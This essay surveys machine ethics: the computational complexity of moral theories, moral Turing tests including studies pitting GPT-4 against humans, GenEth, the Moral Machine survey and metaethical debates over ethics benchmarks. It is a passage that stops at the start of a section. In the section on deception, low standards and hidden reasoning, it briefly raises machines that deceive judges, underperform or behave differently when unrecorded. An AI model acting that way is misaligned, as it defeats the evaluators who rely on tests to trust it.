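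P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. "Does the quick rule gain at least 13 life-years?" is in P. "Does any selection gain at least 14?" is in NP, the class of questions for which a program can check a proposed "yes" in polynomial time. If the proposed selection is B and C, the program only has to add up their hours and life-years.

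A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The question about the best selection is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method finds the best selection in every case. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026.

Even if P ≠ NP, the computation required could grow faster than any polynomial but slower than exponentially, although Stenseke's introduction to the subject suggests that it must grow exponentially.

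An undecidable problem is one that no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. The general form of the specialist's problem becomes undecidable if she must plan for an unlimited future and can judge her patients' condition only from unreliable tests. This result does not depend on P ≠ NP.

### The problems behind each theory

Stenseke assumes that a moral problem comes with exact inputs and a clear goal, and that the machine must solve it exactly. The table lists some of the problems he assigns to each theory. PSPACE is the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, so if P ≠ NP, its hardest problems (the PSPACE-complete ones) can't be solved in polynomial time either.

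| Theory | Problem | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Find the best of *n* actions | *n* queries | An oracle gives the value of each outcome |
| Consequentialism | Find the best combination of *n* actions | 2ⁿ − 1 queries | Any combination may have any value |
| Consequentialism | Calculate how likely an outcome is | NP-hard | Causes may be connected in any pattern |
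| Consequentialism | Plan a limited number of steps with partial information | PSPACE-complete | The agent knows the relevant probabilities |
| Deontology | Look up the rule for a situation | Constant time | Somebody has stored a rule for every situation |
| Deontology | Find the stable strategies that benefit everyone most | NP-hard | The players know what game they are playing |
| Virtue ethics | Learn the best simple rule from inconsistent examples | NP-hard | The rule is a weighted sum with a threshold |

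The figure of 2ⁿ − 1 counts questions to the oracle, so it holds whether or not P = NP. The machine must ask about every combination because, if any combination may have any value, the one it skipped could be the best. If the order of actions also matters, ten actions give 9,864,100 possible plans instead of 1,023. But the assumption that any combination may have any value is extreme. The benefit of treating both B and C, for example, is roughly the sum of the two separate benefits, and a program can use such regularities to skip most combinations.

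Real agents have no oracle and must predict outcomes themselves. In Stenseke's example, a network of eight events, public holidays and rain affect how stressed the railway staff are, and their stress affects whether a trolley runs away. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. If the events form a chain, each causing the next, computation time grows only in proportion to the chain's length. Planning can also be hard. In one problem, a kindergarten has fewer babysitters than children, and unwatched children get into mischief. Deciding whom to watch is PSPACE-hard, even if a plan close to the best is acceptable.

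Rules seem to need less computation than other approaches only because somebody has already worked out the right response to each situation, and the machine still has to recognise which situation it is in. A more ambitious rule such as "treat others as they would like to be treated" requires one check for every combination of action, preference and person. With 20 actions, 10 preferences and 100 people, a computer can easily do the 20,000 checks, but finding out what the 100 people prefer is much harder.

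Some deontologists justify rules by showing that everyone could agree to them. Stenseke models this with game theory, in which a set of strategies is stable if nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Finding the stable set with the greatest joint benefit is NP-hard. If players can follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, a program can find a stable arrangement in polynomial time, but finding the best one is still NP-hard in most of the games studied. Two perfectly rational players who know how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma they will play betray each other from the start. Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation, which leaves both better off, can become stable if their memories are too small to count the rounds.

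The computation needed to reason about norms also depends on the logic. Input/output logic leads to NP-hard problems, whereas one version of defeasible deontic logic is tractable because its language is very restricted. Neufeld's supervisor uses a logic from the defeasible deontic family.

Stenseke reduces virtue ethics to learning, since he sees no way to express flourishing, emotion and tradition as a computation. Suppose a machine must choose among a million possible definitions of courage, one of which is correct. To have a 99% chance of an error rate of at most 5%, it needs about (1/0.05) × ln(1,000,000/0.01), or 369, labelled examples. This assumes that later cases come from the same source as the examples. Finding a definition that fits the examples can be harder than collecting them. If the labels are consistent, a program can find a suitable weighted sum of features in polynomial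 time. If they are inconsistent, as they will be when people disagree about courage, finding the weighted sum with the fewest errors is NP-hard. A machine that learned rules or utilities instead would face the same difficulty.

### Judging a plan and finding one

A machine may only need to know whether a plan it already has is permissible. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, studied this question by extending principles like those in HERA from single actions to sequences of actions. The complexity of judging a plan varies greatly with the principle:

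| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | linear time |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not prevent any harm present at the end | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm present at the end is a means to a goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it meets five conditions, including the ones for deontology and instrumental harm | co-NP-complete |
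| Utilitarianism | no reachable outcome is better | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan would prevent any harm present at the end | PSPACE-complete |

Co-NP is like NP, except that a program can quickly check evidence for a "no" answer rather than a "yes". Showing that a plan violates "do no harm" requires naming a harm and a set of actions whose omission would have prevented it. Showing that the plan complies may require ruling out every set of its actions, and a plan with 20 actions has about a million of them. Checking the actions one at a time is not enough, because sometimes only omitting several together would change the outcome. If an agent turns on a lamp and lights a candle, for example, the room would have stayed dark only if the agent had done neither.

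Utilitarianism is harder to check because whether a plan is permissible depends on everything else the agent could have done. Lindner and colleagues prove this by taking an arbitrary planning problem and adding two actions. The first earns one point immediately, and the second earns another point only after the agent has reached the original problem's goal. A plan consisting of the first action alone is permissible exactly when that goal cannot be reached. A method for judging such plans could therefore decide whether any given planning problem has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete question.

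Deontology needs little computation in the model because an engineer has already entered a utility of −1 for pushing a man off a bridge. We can infer little about Kant's ethics from this. Singh and Olson derive their verdicts by proof, and questions of provability can be undecidable. The table ranks particular formalisations, so a different version of the same theory could fall in a different class.

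Finding a plan is PSPACE-complete even without any ethical principle. A deontological planner can delete the forbidden actions at the start, but it must still solve an ordinary planning problem with the rest. Judging a plan by utilitarianism is as hard as finding one. Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, describe a similar contrast for ranked values like the aircraft's. A program can compare two given plans in polynomial time, but deciding whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete and may require an enormous search. Their example is a robot that shares toys between two children. If it has only one toy, it gives the toy to a child when making sure the children have something to play with ranks first, and keeps the toy when equality ranks first.

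One compromise is to relax the search for a plan but keep the moral check exact. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) adapts a standard search algorithm to look for plans that satisfy "do no harm". The algorithm penalises unfinished plans that contain avoidable harm but does not discard them, because a later action may undo the harm. It checks each finished plan in full before accepting it. The plan it returns may take more steps than necessary, but this is usually much less serious than harming someone.

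### The moral tractability thesis

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, assuming that P ≠ NP and that no physical computer is dramatically faster than a standard one. (The printed sentence requires the second assumption, known as the extended Church–Turing thesis, to be false, but the argument needs it to be true.) His conclusion is too strong for the NP-hard problems. The results rule out a machine that solves them both correctly and quickly in every case, but a slow machine could always be right, and a fast one could be right in every case it actually meets.

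He also proposes the moral tractability thesis, which holds that moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought are subject to limits on computation. It extends the idea from cognitive science that a theory of how people think must not credit them with calculations they could not carry out. "Tractable" here covers problems in P and also those that are hard only when a particular feature of the input is large, provided this feature stays small in practice.

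As a claim about psychology, the thesis is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows which model of computation fits the brain. Its moral part is more contentious. Stenseke argues that a theory meant to guide action should pose only problems that its followers can solve, since "ought" implies "can". He suggests that this could also help decide who is to blame, by distinguishing agents who acted badly from those who lacked the time, memory or knowledge to do better.

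Utilitarians can reasonably reply that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered the greatest happiness as a criterion of right action and did not expect people to calculate it before every choice. An act can be the best available even if nobody could have identified it, just as a chess move can be the best on the board even if no player finds it. Stenseke notes this distinction and applies his requirement to theories only insofar as they guide action. The thesis therefore does not refute utilitarianism as a criterion, but a machine's designers also need a procedure for choosing acts, which they must justify separately.

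### Which approximation is acceptable?

The most natural objection is that worst-case results are a poor guide to typical cases. In the specialist's problem, for example, if treatments take whole hours and the budget is 1,000 hours, a program can solve the problem for 30 patients with a table of about 30,000 entries. The problem is hard only when the numbers have very many digits, and even then known methods come within 1% of the best result in polynomial time. Stenseke accepts that small or well-structured problems can be manageable, but replies that real problems are not guaranteed to have such structure. An engineer who models a tangled network of causes as a chain gets an answer quickly, but the model may misrepresent the problem. The engineer therefore has to show that the machine's working conditions resemble the easy cases.

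People approximate too, which is a good reason not to fail a machine merely for missing the optimum, but it does not make human performance the right standard. A computer can compare all 16 selections of patients in an instant, so a hospital would have no excuse for using one that settled for A and D. Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on the time and computing power available, which differ between a car about to crash and a hospital planning next month's operations.

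Another suggestion is to require actions to be permissible instead of optimal. Stenseke answers that one would still have to specify how far from the optimum an action may fall. Lindner and colleagues also show that judging permissibility is itself co-NP-complete under "do no harm" and double effect. If a checker runs out of time, rejecting the plans it has not cleared is the cautious choice, unless doing nothing is also dangerous, as it was in the burning house.

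A test for moral machines therefore has to specify an acceptable approximation, and a percentage is not enough. The quick rule achieves 93% of the best possible total, but it treats A and D and turns away B and C, who could not learn why from the percentage. The figure also depends on whether one measures what is saved or what is lost. Suppose 10,000 life-years are at stake and the best plan saves all but 10. A plan guaranteed to save 99% as many could lose about 110, eleven times as many as the best plan loses. Both descriptions are correct, and complexity theory cannot settle which to use because the choice is a moral one.

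## The moral Turing test

Specifying how close a machine must come to the best possible action requires a theory of which action is best. An alternative is to compare the machine with people. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed such a test for intelligence, which a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a human's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it to ethics in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, recalls in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010) that he started by asking whether a computer could calculate what theories such as Kant's or Bentham's require. He asked Varner to join him because Varner was an ethicist.

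### From imitation to comparison

In the moral Turing test, a judge discusses morality with a human and a machine without knowing which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot identify it more often than they would by guessing. The test is appealing because nobody has to decide which moral theory is correct. Kantians and utilitarians can both serve as judges, because the result depends only on how often judges correctly identify the machine.

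A machine can talk well about morality and still behave badly. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore considered showing judges pairs of descriptions of what a human and a machine had actually done, with all identifying references removed. But a machine might fail this test by behaving too well. If it always admitted its mistakes, for example, judges would soon learn to recognise it. In their comparative moral Turing test, the judges instead say which agent, if either, is less moral, and the machine passes unless they choose it.

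This change removes some of the neutrality that made the test attractive. The organisers have no independent way to check which agent was less moral, so the result depends on the judges' own moral views. Suppose a robot lies to the murderer at the door and a human tells him the truth. Judges who think lying is always wrong will rank the robot lower, and most others will rank it higher. The comparative test therefore requires judges to agree about the case, though they still don't need a shared theory, since they can agree for different reasons.

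*The Turing triage test* has a similar name but concerns a machine's moral standing, not its conduct. It starts from a dilemma in which only one of two people can be saved. A machine passes if the choice would still be a real dilemma with the machine in place of one of them. A care robot that behaves well could easily fail this test.

### Learning principles from ethicists

Anderson and Anderson (2014) used ethicists' verdicts both to produce a machine's principles and to check them. Their program, GenEth, learns from pairs of actions that ethicists have ranked. One set of cases concerns whether a car should take control from its driver. Each action gets a score for avoiding collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. If the driver keeps drifting out of lane with nothing ahead, taking control scores +1 for staying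 in lane and −1 for autonomy, and leaving the driver in control scores the reverse. The ethicist prefers taking control, so GenEth records a difference of +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy.

The program starts with a principle under which every action is as good as every other. It then adds minimum differences until the principle accepts all the ethicist's rankings and none of their reversals. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. From six driving cases it learned that one action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

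- It is at least one point better on staying in lane.
- It is at least one point better on avoiding collisions.
- It is at least one point better on preventing harm.
- It is at least one point better on the speed limit and at most one point worse on preventing harm.
- It is at most one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

This principle fits all six cases, but its first condition is alarming. Suppose a driver swerves out of lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control does more to keep the car in lane, so it meets the first condition even though the car would hit the child. Leaving the driver alone meets the third condition. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other, which amounts to a tie in GenEth. None of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety. Anderson and Anderson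 acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything, and expect further cases to refine the principle.

An "ethical Turing test" compared GenEth's principles with the judgments of five ethicists, who answered 28 questions about medication reminders, patients' treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%, and on every question most of them agreed with the system. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment.

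The 88% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time; the other four agreed in 95 of 112 instances, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and its principles reproduce the training verdicts by design. On those questions, the test measured whether other ethicists agreed with the verdicts the project had entered. Only two of the driving questions were new. One concerned a driver slightly over the speed limit and the other a driver braking for a bale of hay, so neither could reveal the problem with the swerving driver.

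Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise the agreement by rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features. That would probably work, but would also leave the ethicists less to notice for themselves. Despite its name, the test is closer to an exam that experts mark than to an imitation game, since nobody has to guess which answers came from the machine. It therefore only works if the experts agree. Anderson and Anderson accept this and argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

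### GPT-4 against undergraduates

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed was the first systematic trial of both the original and the comparative test. They recruited a sample of American adults representative in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 286 of them. The participants read descriptions of ten transgressions. Five were moral, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

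For each transgression, participants compared two short passages explaining why the act was or was not wrong. One came from a set of answers by 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course, from which raters had picked the best. The other was the first answer that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to the same question, with a limit of 600 characters. Participants did not converse with GPT-4, and the researchers did not ask it to pretend to be human.

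At first, participants did not know that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They compared the passages on ten qualities and could state no preference. They favoured GPT-4 on seven: intelligence, rationality, trustworthiness, virtue, fairness, being a better person, and how far they agreed with it. The passages did not differ significantly on compassion, emotion or bias. Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, but this mainly reflects how consistently participants preferred GPT-4. Out of every ten pairs, participants on average chose GPT-4 as more intelligent in three more pairs than they chose the human, and as more virtuous in only about one more.

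The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but about 71% of the answers were correct, and 80% of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, much as Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared a good machine might.

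It is less clear how participants identified GPT-4's passages. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of the answers may have revealed their source. Asked what differences they had noticed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. In free comments, 68% of participants described the computer's passages as more rational or less emotional at least once. But participants gave all these explanations after learning that a computer was involved.

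Participants in the study preferred GPT-4 more strongly on the moral transgressions than on the conventional ones, but they were slightly better at identifying it on the conventional ones. This also counts against quality as the main clue, because participants who relied on quality should have identified GPT-4 more easily on the moral transgressions. Style seems the likelier explanation, although only an experiment with passages matched for length and wording could settle the question.

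The comparison was also an easy test for GPT-4. Almost everyone already knows that armed robbery is wrong, and GPT-4 only had to explain why. Aharoni and colleagues note that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral transgressions from conventional ones. The study is now dated, since it tested a single model from 2023, which answered each question once.

### Against a professional ethicist

Later studies used a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times Magazine*. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes two of them. In one, a team including Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School gave GPT-4 dilemmas it had not seen. Ratings by students, ethical experts and 100 people recruited online showed no significant difference in value between its advice and Appiah's.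 In the other, by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 900 people recruited online rated advice from the later GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone who reads an answer quickly may reject it because they have not given it as much thought as Appiah did. This is a strong objection to relying on the 900 online ratings, but a weaker one to Terwiesch's study as a whole, which also asked experts. Terwiesch himself notes that a persuasive writer can convince readers that the advice is good, so both groups' ratings may partly measure prose style.

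People also rate moral advice highly when it comes without reasons. In a 2026 experiment, participants put moral questions to Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence but saw the lack of justifications as a shortcoming. They also considered the agents trustworthy but hesitated to rely on such systems in future. The high scores are not surprising, because Delphi's developers had tested whether its answers matched a crowd's, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Its verdicts should therefore sound right to most people. The scores measure how competent participants thought Delphi was, not whether it reached its answers for good reasons.

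### Deception, low standards and hidden reasoning

Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that no test of this kind is enough to evaluate an autonomous system. One of their objections is that the test rewards deception, because the machine has to imitate a human. If a judge asks whether it has ever let down a friend, for example, it has to invent a friend to sound human. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the comparative version, in which the machine doesn't have to seem human. But the machine still has to please the judges, and Terwiesch's point about persuasion applies whenever they evaluate words. Judging recorded actions would help, provided the machine behaves the same way when it isn't being recorded.

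They also object that a machine can pass while performing worse than it could. The original test even penalises a machine for being noticeably better than people. The comparative version removes this penalty, but the machine still only has to do as well as the human it is compared with. A hospital computer that settled for patients A and D would pass if the specialist beside it did the same. The organisers also decide how good a machine should be when they choose whether to compare it with an undergraduate or with Appiah.

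The comparative version does not overcome their third objection, that a verdict does not reveal the reasoning behind it. Judges would give equal marks to the two self-driving cars that hit a dog, although their intentions differed. Asking the machine to explain itself, as Aharoni and colleagues in effect did, only gives the judges more text to evaluate. A good explanation of why robbery is wrong does not show whether the system would steal if it could.

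Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Designers should make the system transparent and have it represent explicitly how norms lead to its decisions, so that people can examine its reasoning as well as the result. This would distinguish the two cars if their intentions were written down. But the smart home that would not evacuate also had explicit principles, and a comparative test of that one scenario would have exposed its fault at once. Every current language model would also fail Arnold and Scheutz's standard, since nobody can inspect its norms in this way. That seems reasonable for a machine alone with a patient, but harsh for a program that only gives advice.

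### A test for a limited domain

A year before Arnold and Scheutz's paper, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) offered a partial defence of the comparative test in *Issues in robot ethics*. They accept that for Aristotle and Kant, acting well is not the same as being good, because the agent's reasons matter. But they point out that we also have only behaviour to go on when we judge other people. If we call someone generous because of what she does, it is not obvious why a robot should have to show more. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof of a robot's inner life, but it is less convincing against Arnold and Scheutz, because engineers can often inspect a program more directly than anyone can inspect another person's mind.

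Gerdes and Øhrstrøm do not expect a machine to pass the moral Turing test in every situation. They draw on the logician Arthur Prior, who held that one could infer a person's present obligation automatically from complete knowledge of the situation and the relevant moral rules. Nobody has such knowledge, so Gerdes and Øhrstrøm recommend building robots for a restricted domain, within a limited space and time. Each robot's program would represent possible futures as branches and evaluate them using a logic that combines time, possibility and obligation. That logic might include the principle that whatever is obligatory must be possible.

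Gerdes and Øhrstrøm illustrate the limits of this approach with the film *I, Robot*. A detective is trying to save a 12-year-old girl from drowning when a robot rescues him instead, having calculated that he is more likely to survive. The detective is sure that a human would have saved the girl. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that every formal system of ethics will have unacceptable consequences in some situation. One film scene is weak evidence for such a general claim, and many people would side with the robot. The scene does show how a comparative test could go wrong, because a panel might disagree about the robot's choice, and the result would then depend on who was chosen to judge.

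Gerdes and Øhrstrøm add that people also have to revise their moral views when they meet new cases, so needing to do the same should not disqualify a robot. They concede that a system which passes may not make satisfactory decisions in practice. The test is therefore more useful for rejecting machines than for approving them. If a panel of people with different moral outlooks agrees that a care robot treats patients worse than an ordinary carer does, its makers have good reason to keep it out of people's homes. The panel learns much less if it finds the robot no worse, because it has seen only a few situations and the carer may not have been very good.

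## The Moral Machine survey and the search for an ethics benchmark

In June 2016 researchers opened the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people, rather than a small panel of judges, what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed and somebody would die whichever way it went. Its creators wanted to find out what the public expected of such cars, but other researchers have since used the answers to score machines.

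### Forty million decisions

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed two groups of up to five characters, and the respondent chose which group a self-driving car should spare. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving would kill a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. Each session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of them drawn from a pool of about 26 million.

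The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six were the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the characters were pedestrians or passengers, and whether sparing them required the car to swerve. To measure the effect of age, for example, Awad and colleagues subtracted the probability that visitors spared an old group from the probability that they spared a young one. Visitors choosing between a young group and an old one had to spare one of them, so the difference of 0.49 means that they spared the young about three times in four.

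Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people who were crossing legally, had high status, were fit or were female, but less strongly. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for not swerving were weaker still.

Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, where the preference for humans over pets was also weaker. People favoured high-status characters more strongly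 in countries with greater economic inequality, so a car that copied local preferences would favour the rich most in the most unequal countries.

Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as decisive. The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, and the dilemmas left no doubt about who the characters were or who would die. The results also conflict with a German government commission's 2017 proposal, which would forbid self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age.

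### From survey to yardstick

Some researchers nevertheless treated the survey as a guide to what cars should do. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, for example, describes turning the values revealed by the survey into comparative costs as a first step towards a model that can make such decisions ethically. Others used the survey to score existing systems. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) put between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas to each of 52 language models. They calculated the nine effects for each model and measured its distance from human judgement as √(*d*₁² + … + *d*₉²), where *d*₁ to *d*₉ are the differences between the model's effects and the human ones.

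The closest model was a January 2024 version of GPT-4, at a distance of 0.6, and the farthest were two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family, at about 2. Updates brought some models closer to the human averages and moved others further away. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by about 21%. Takemoto describes this as the emergence of more reliable moral judgement, but acknowledges that such dilemmas have no objective ground truth.

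A shorter distance from the human averages does not obviously make a system more ethical. A car could ignore age, sex, fitness and status, as the German rules require, and otherwise match the human averages exactly. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's rounded figures, the human effects for these factors are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the car's distance would be √(0.25 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09), or 0.62, which is no better than GPT-4's. Another German rule gives human life priority over animal life. If the car always followed that rule too, the effect of species would rise from the human average of 0.6 to 1, and the distance would grow to 0.74 even though the car obeyed more of the official rules.

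The species figure also shows why it is odd to ask one machine to match an average. An effect of 0.6 means that visitors saved the humans about four times in five. A model that matched it would save the pets about one time in five, and hardly anyone would want a car that did so. bin Ahmad and Takemoto count GPT-4's near-certain preference for humans as a departure from human judgement, and worry more generally that strong preferences make models too rigid. They may be right about some factors, but not about species.

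### The argument against ethics benchmarks

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni, a philosopher and an AI researcher, argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, which scores a system's outputs against the dataset.
2. The score measures success at a task only if the dataset supplies the right answers, known as the ground truth. A photograph labelled "zebra", for example, should show a zebra.
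3. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs the morally right answer to each question.
4. Surveys supply only what people say they would prefer, and nothing about what a car ought to do follows from that alone.
5. Dilemmas do not supply right answers either, because philosophers design them to bring out conflicting intuitions.
6. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of ethics is therefore assuming that moral facts exist and that we can know them, which philosophers dispute.

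According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022), Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley to think about abortion and double effect, partly because readers have fewer settled opinions about trolleys than about abortion. Comparing versions of the case helps philosophers find out why people judge them differently, but does not tell them which judgement is right.

LaCroix and Luccioni add that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral facts, because of the "long tail" of rare situations. No dataset can include them all, and a machine may do serious harm in an unfamiliar one.

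The argument succeeds against the Moral Machine. A good score shows that a system agrees with the average visitor, so a company that used it to advertise its car as more ethical would mislead its customers. But "impossible" is too strong a conclusion, because the sixth step shows only that the makers of benchmarks rely on a disputed assumption, which may still be true.

LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a program can learn to recognise unicorns, although there are none. They answer that the pictures of unicorns are real, and that people agree about what a unicorn looks like. This answer concedes a lot to the objection, because people also agree about much of morality. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that one could benchmark agreement with social conventions, but insist on calling it that. They would prefer researchers to talk about "values", because researchers then have to say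 whose values they mean.

That would at least describe the Moral Machine score honestly. But as Baum and Slavkovik (2025) point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, it would not avoid moral choices. Somebody still has to decide whose opinions count, how to elicit them and how to combine them. A global average, a majority vote in each country and a veto for minorities could each give a different answer from the same data.

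### Uncontroversial cases

A benchmark could contain only questions like whether a cleaning robot may push a toddler downstairs to finish cleaning a landing. The point about dilemmas would not apply, because this question isn't a dilemma. The benchmark's makers could assert that the robot must not do it, without inferring the answer from a survey. That assertion is a moral premise, but Kantians and utilitarians both accept it, and nobody is likely to challenge it.

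The long-tail objection still applies, but it would also count against driving tests and medical exams. Neither covers every situation, yet both are useful, mainly because failing is a good reason to keep someone from driving or practising medicine. LaCroix and Luccioni could fairly reply that examiners know roughly how a person who passes will cope with something new, whereas a machine may fail in ways nobody expected. Passing is therefore weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, although failing is equally informative for both.

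The cases in a benchmark of this kind are also unrepresentative, because its makers chose easy ones, and widespread agreement can be mistaken, as it once was about slavery. The benchmark may also become too easy for capable systems. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) notes that language models are approaching the maximum score on older moral benchmarks and may have seen the questions in training. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) argues that such tests detect obviously wrong answers but cannot distinguish shallow reasoning from deep reasoning.

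### What would make an answer correct?

The dispute about ground truth involves two questions from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of morality. The ontological question is whether there are moral facts and, if so, whether they depend on what people think. The epistemic question is how anyone could know them. *The Relativistic Car* (Pölzler, 2021) uses a case from the Moral Machine that shows how much depends on the answers. A car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill a boy crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it will kill an adult crossing legally. Suppose a machine's answer is that the car ought to spare the boy.

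Moral realists believe that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. On this view, the machine's verdict is correct if the car really ought to spare the boy, even if every visitor to the Moral Machine would have spared the adult. Realism therefore implies that a correct answer exists but does not identify it. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, imagine an AI that detects moral properties as a microscope reveals bacteria. People could check its verdict on the boy only by how well it fitted their other values, principles and judgements. If it did not fit, they would not know whether the machine was wrong or they were.

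Relativists believe that moral judgements are true or false relative to a group. In the version Pölzler discusses, a judgement is true if it matches the prevailing moral belief in the society of the person making it. For a French assessor, the machine is correct if most people in France believe that the car ought to spare the boy. A survey could then supply the ground truth, provided its sample was representative. But bin Ahmad and Takemoto's global average would be the wrong standard, because it need not match any society's beliefs. A French and a Japanese assessor could also give the same answer different marks and both be right, wherever the car was driving.

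Pölzler doesn't claim that relativism is true, but thinks it plausible enough for car designers to consider, partly because it is hard to believe that whole cultures are wrong about morality. The usual objection is that relativism makes the prevailing view correct by definition, so anyone who campaigns to change it is wrong until their own view prevails.

According to expressivists, someone who says that the car ought to spare the boy is expressing an attitude, not describing a fact. If they call the machine's answer correct, they are expressing agreement with it. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that on such views a benchmark could measure only how well a system matches people's attitudes. This is less damaging than it sounds, because an expressivist examiner can still hold firm views about the boy and mark accordingly. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that expressivism and similar views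 also leave room for moral reasoning. If the machine says that age should never matter and then spares the boy because he is young, an expressivist can mark it down for inconsistency. But expressivists have to explain why this is inconsistent, and Frank and Klincewicz note that it is hard to see how moral words that only express attitudes keep their meaning in "if" sentences and arguments.

Error theorists, who think that all moral claims are false, would have to reject the benchmark's answer key as well as the machine's answer. Realists and expressivists would probably write similar keys, based on moral judgements that survive criticism. Only relativists have a reason to favour survey results over those judgements when the two conflict.

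### Facts, values and application

People who disagree about the boy may share the same values and disagree only about facts, such as whether the adult has time to jump clear. Evidence could settle this kind of disagreement, and the Moral Machine avoided it by stating who would die. Pölzler mentions that some disagreements about abortion may similarly be about whether a fetus can feel pain.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about values. One person may think that the boy's longer future gives him a stronger claim, while another thinks that every life has an equal claim. In a disagreement about application, people share a principle but dispute what it implies. They may agree that someone who knowingly breaks a traffic rule should bear more of the risk, but disagree about whether a six-year-old does so knowingly.

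Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of language models should examine values and application separately. They distinguish two tasks:

- The value problem is to predict the distribution of judgements that a given population would make about a question.
- The norm problem is to reach a judgement by validly deriving it from the principles of a given moral theory and the relevant features of the case.

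A model may do well at one task and badly at the other. For example, it might predict that three-quarters of visitors will spare the young but be unable to work out what a Kantian should conclude about the boy.

The norm problem avoids much of LaCroix and Luccioni's argument, because an answer can be right relative to a theory whether or not the theory is true. Testing answers against a theory would, like formal verification, leave open whether anyone should accept the theory. The right answers would also be harder to agree on than the definition suggests. Kantians disagree about what Kant's test implies about murder, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that no shared dataset records what each theory requires.

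### Four challenges for a benchmark

In 2026 Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, surveyed the existing benchmarks and identified four challenges that they had not met.

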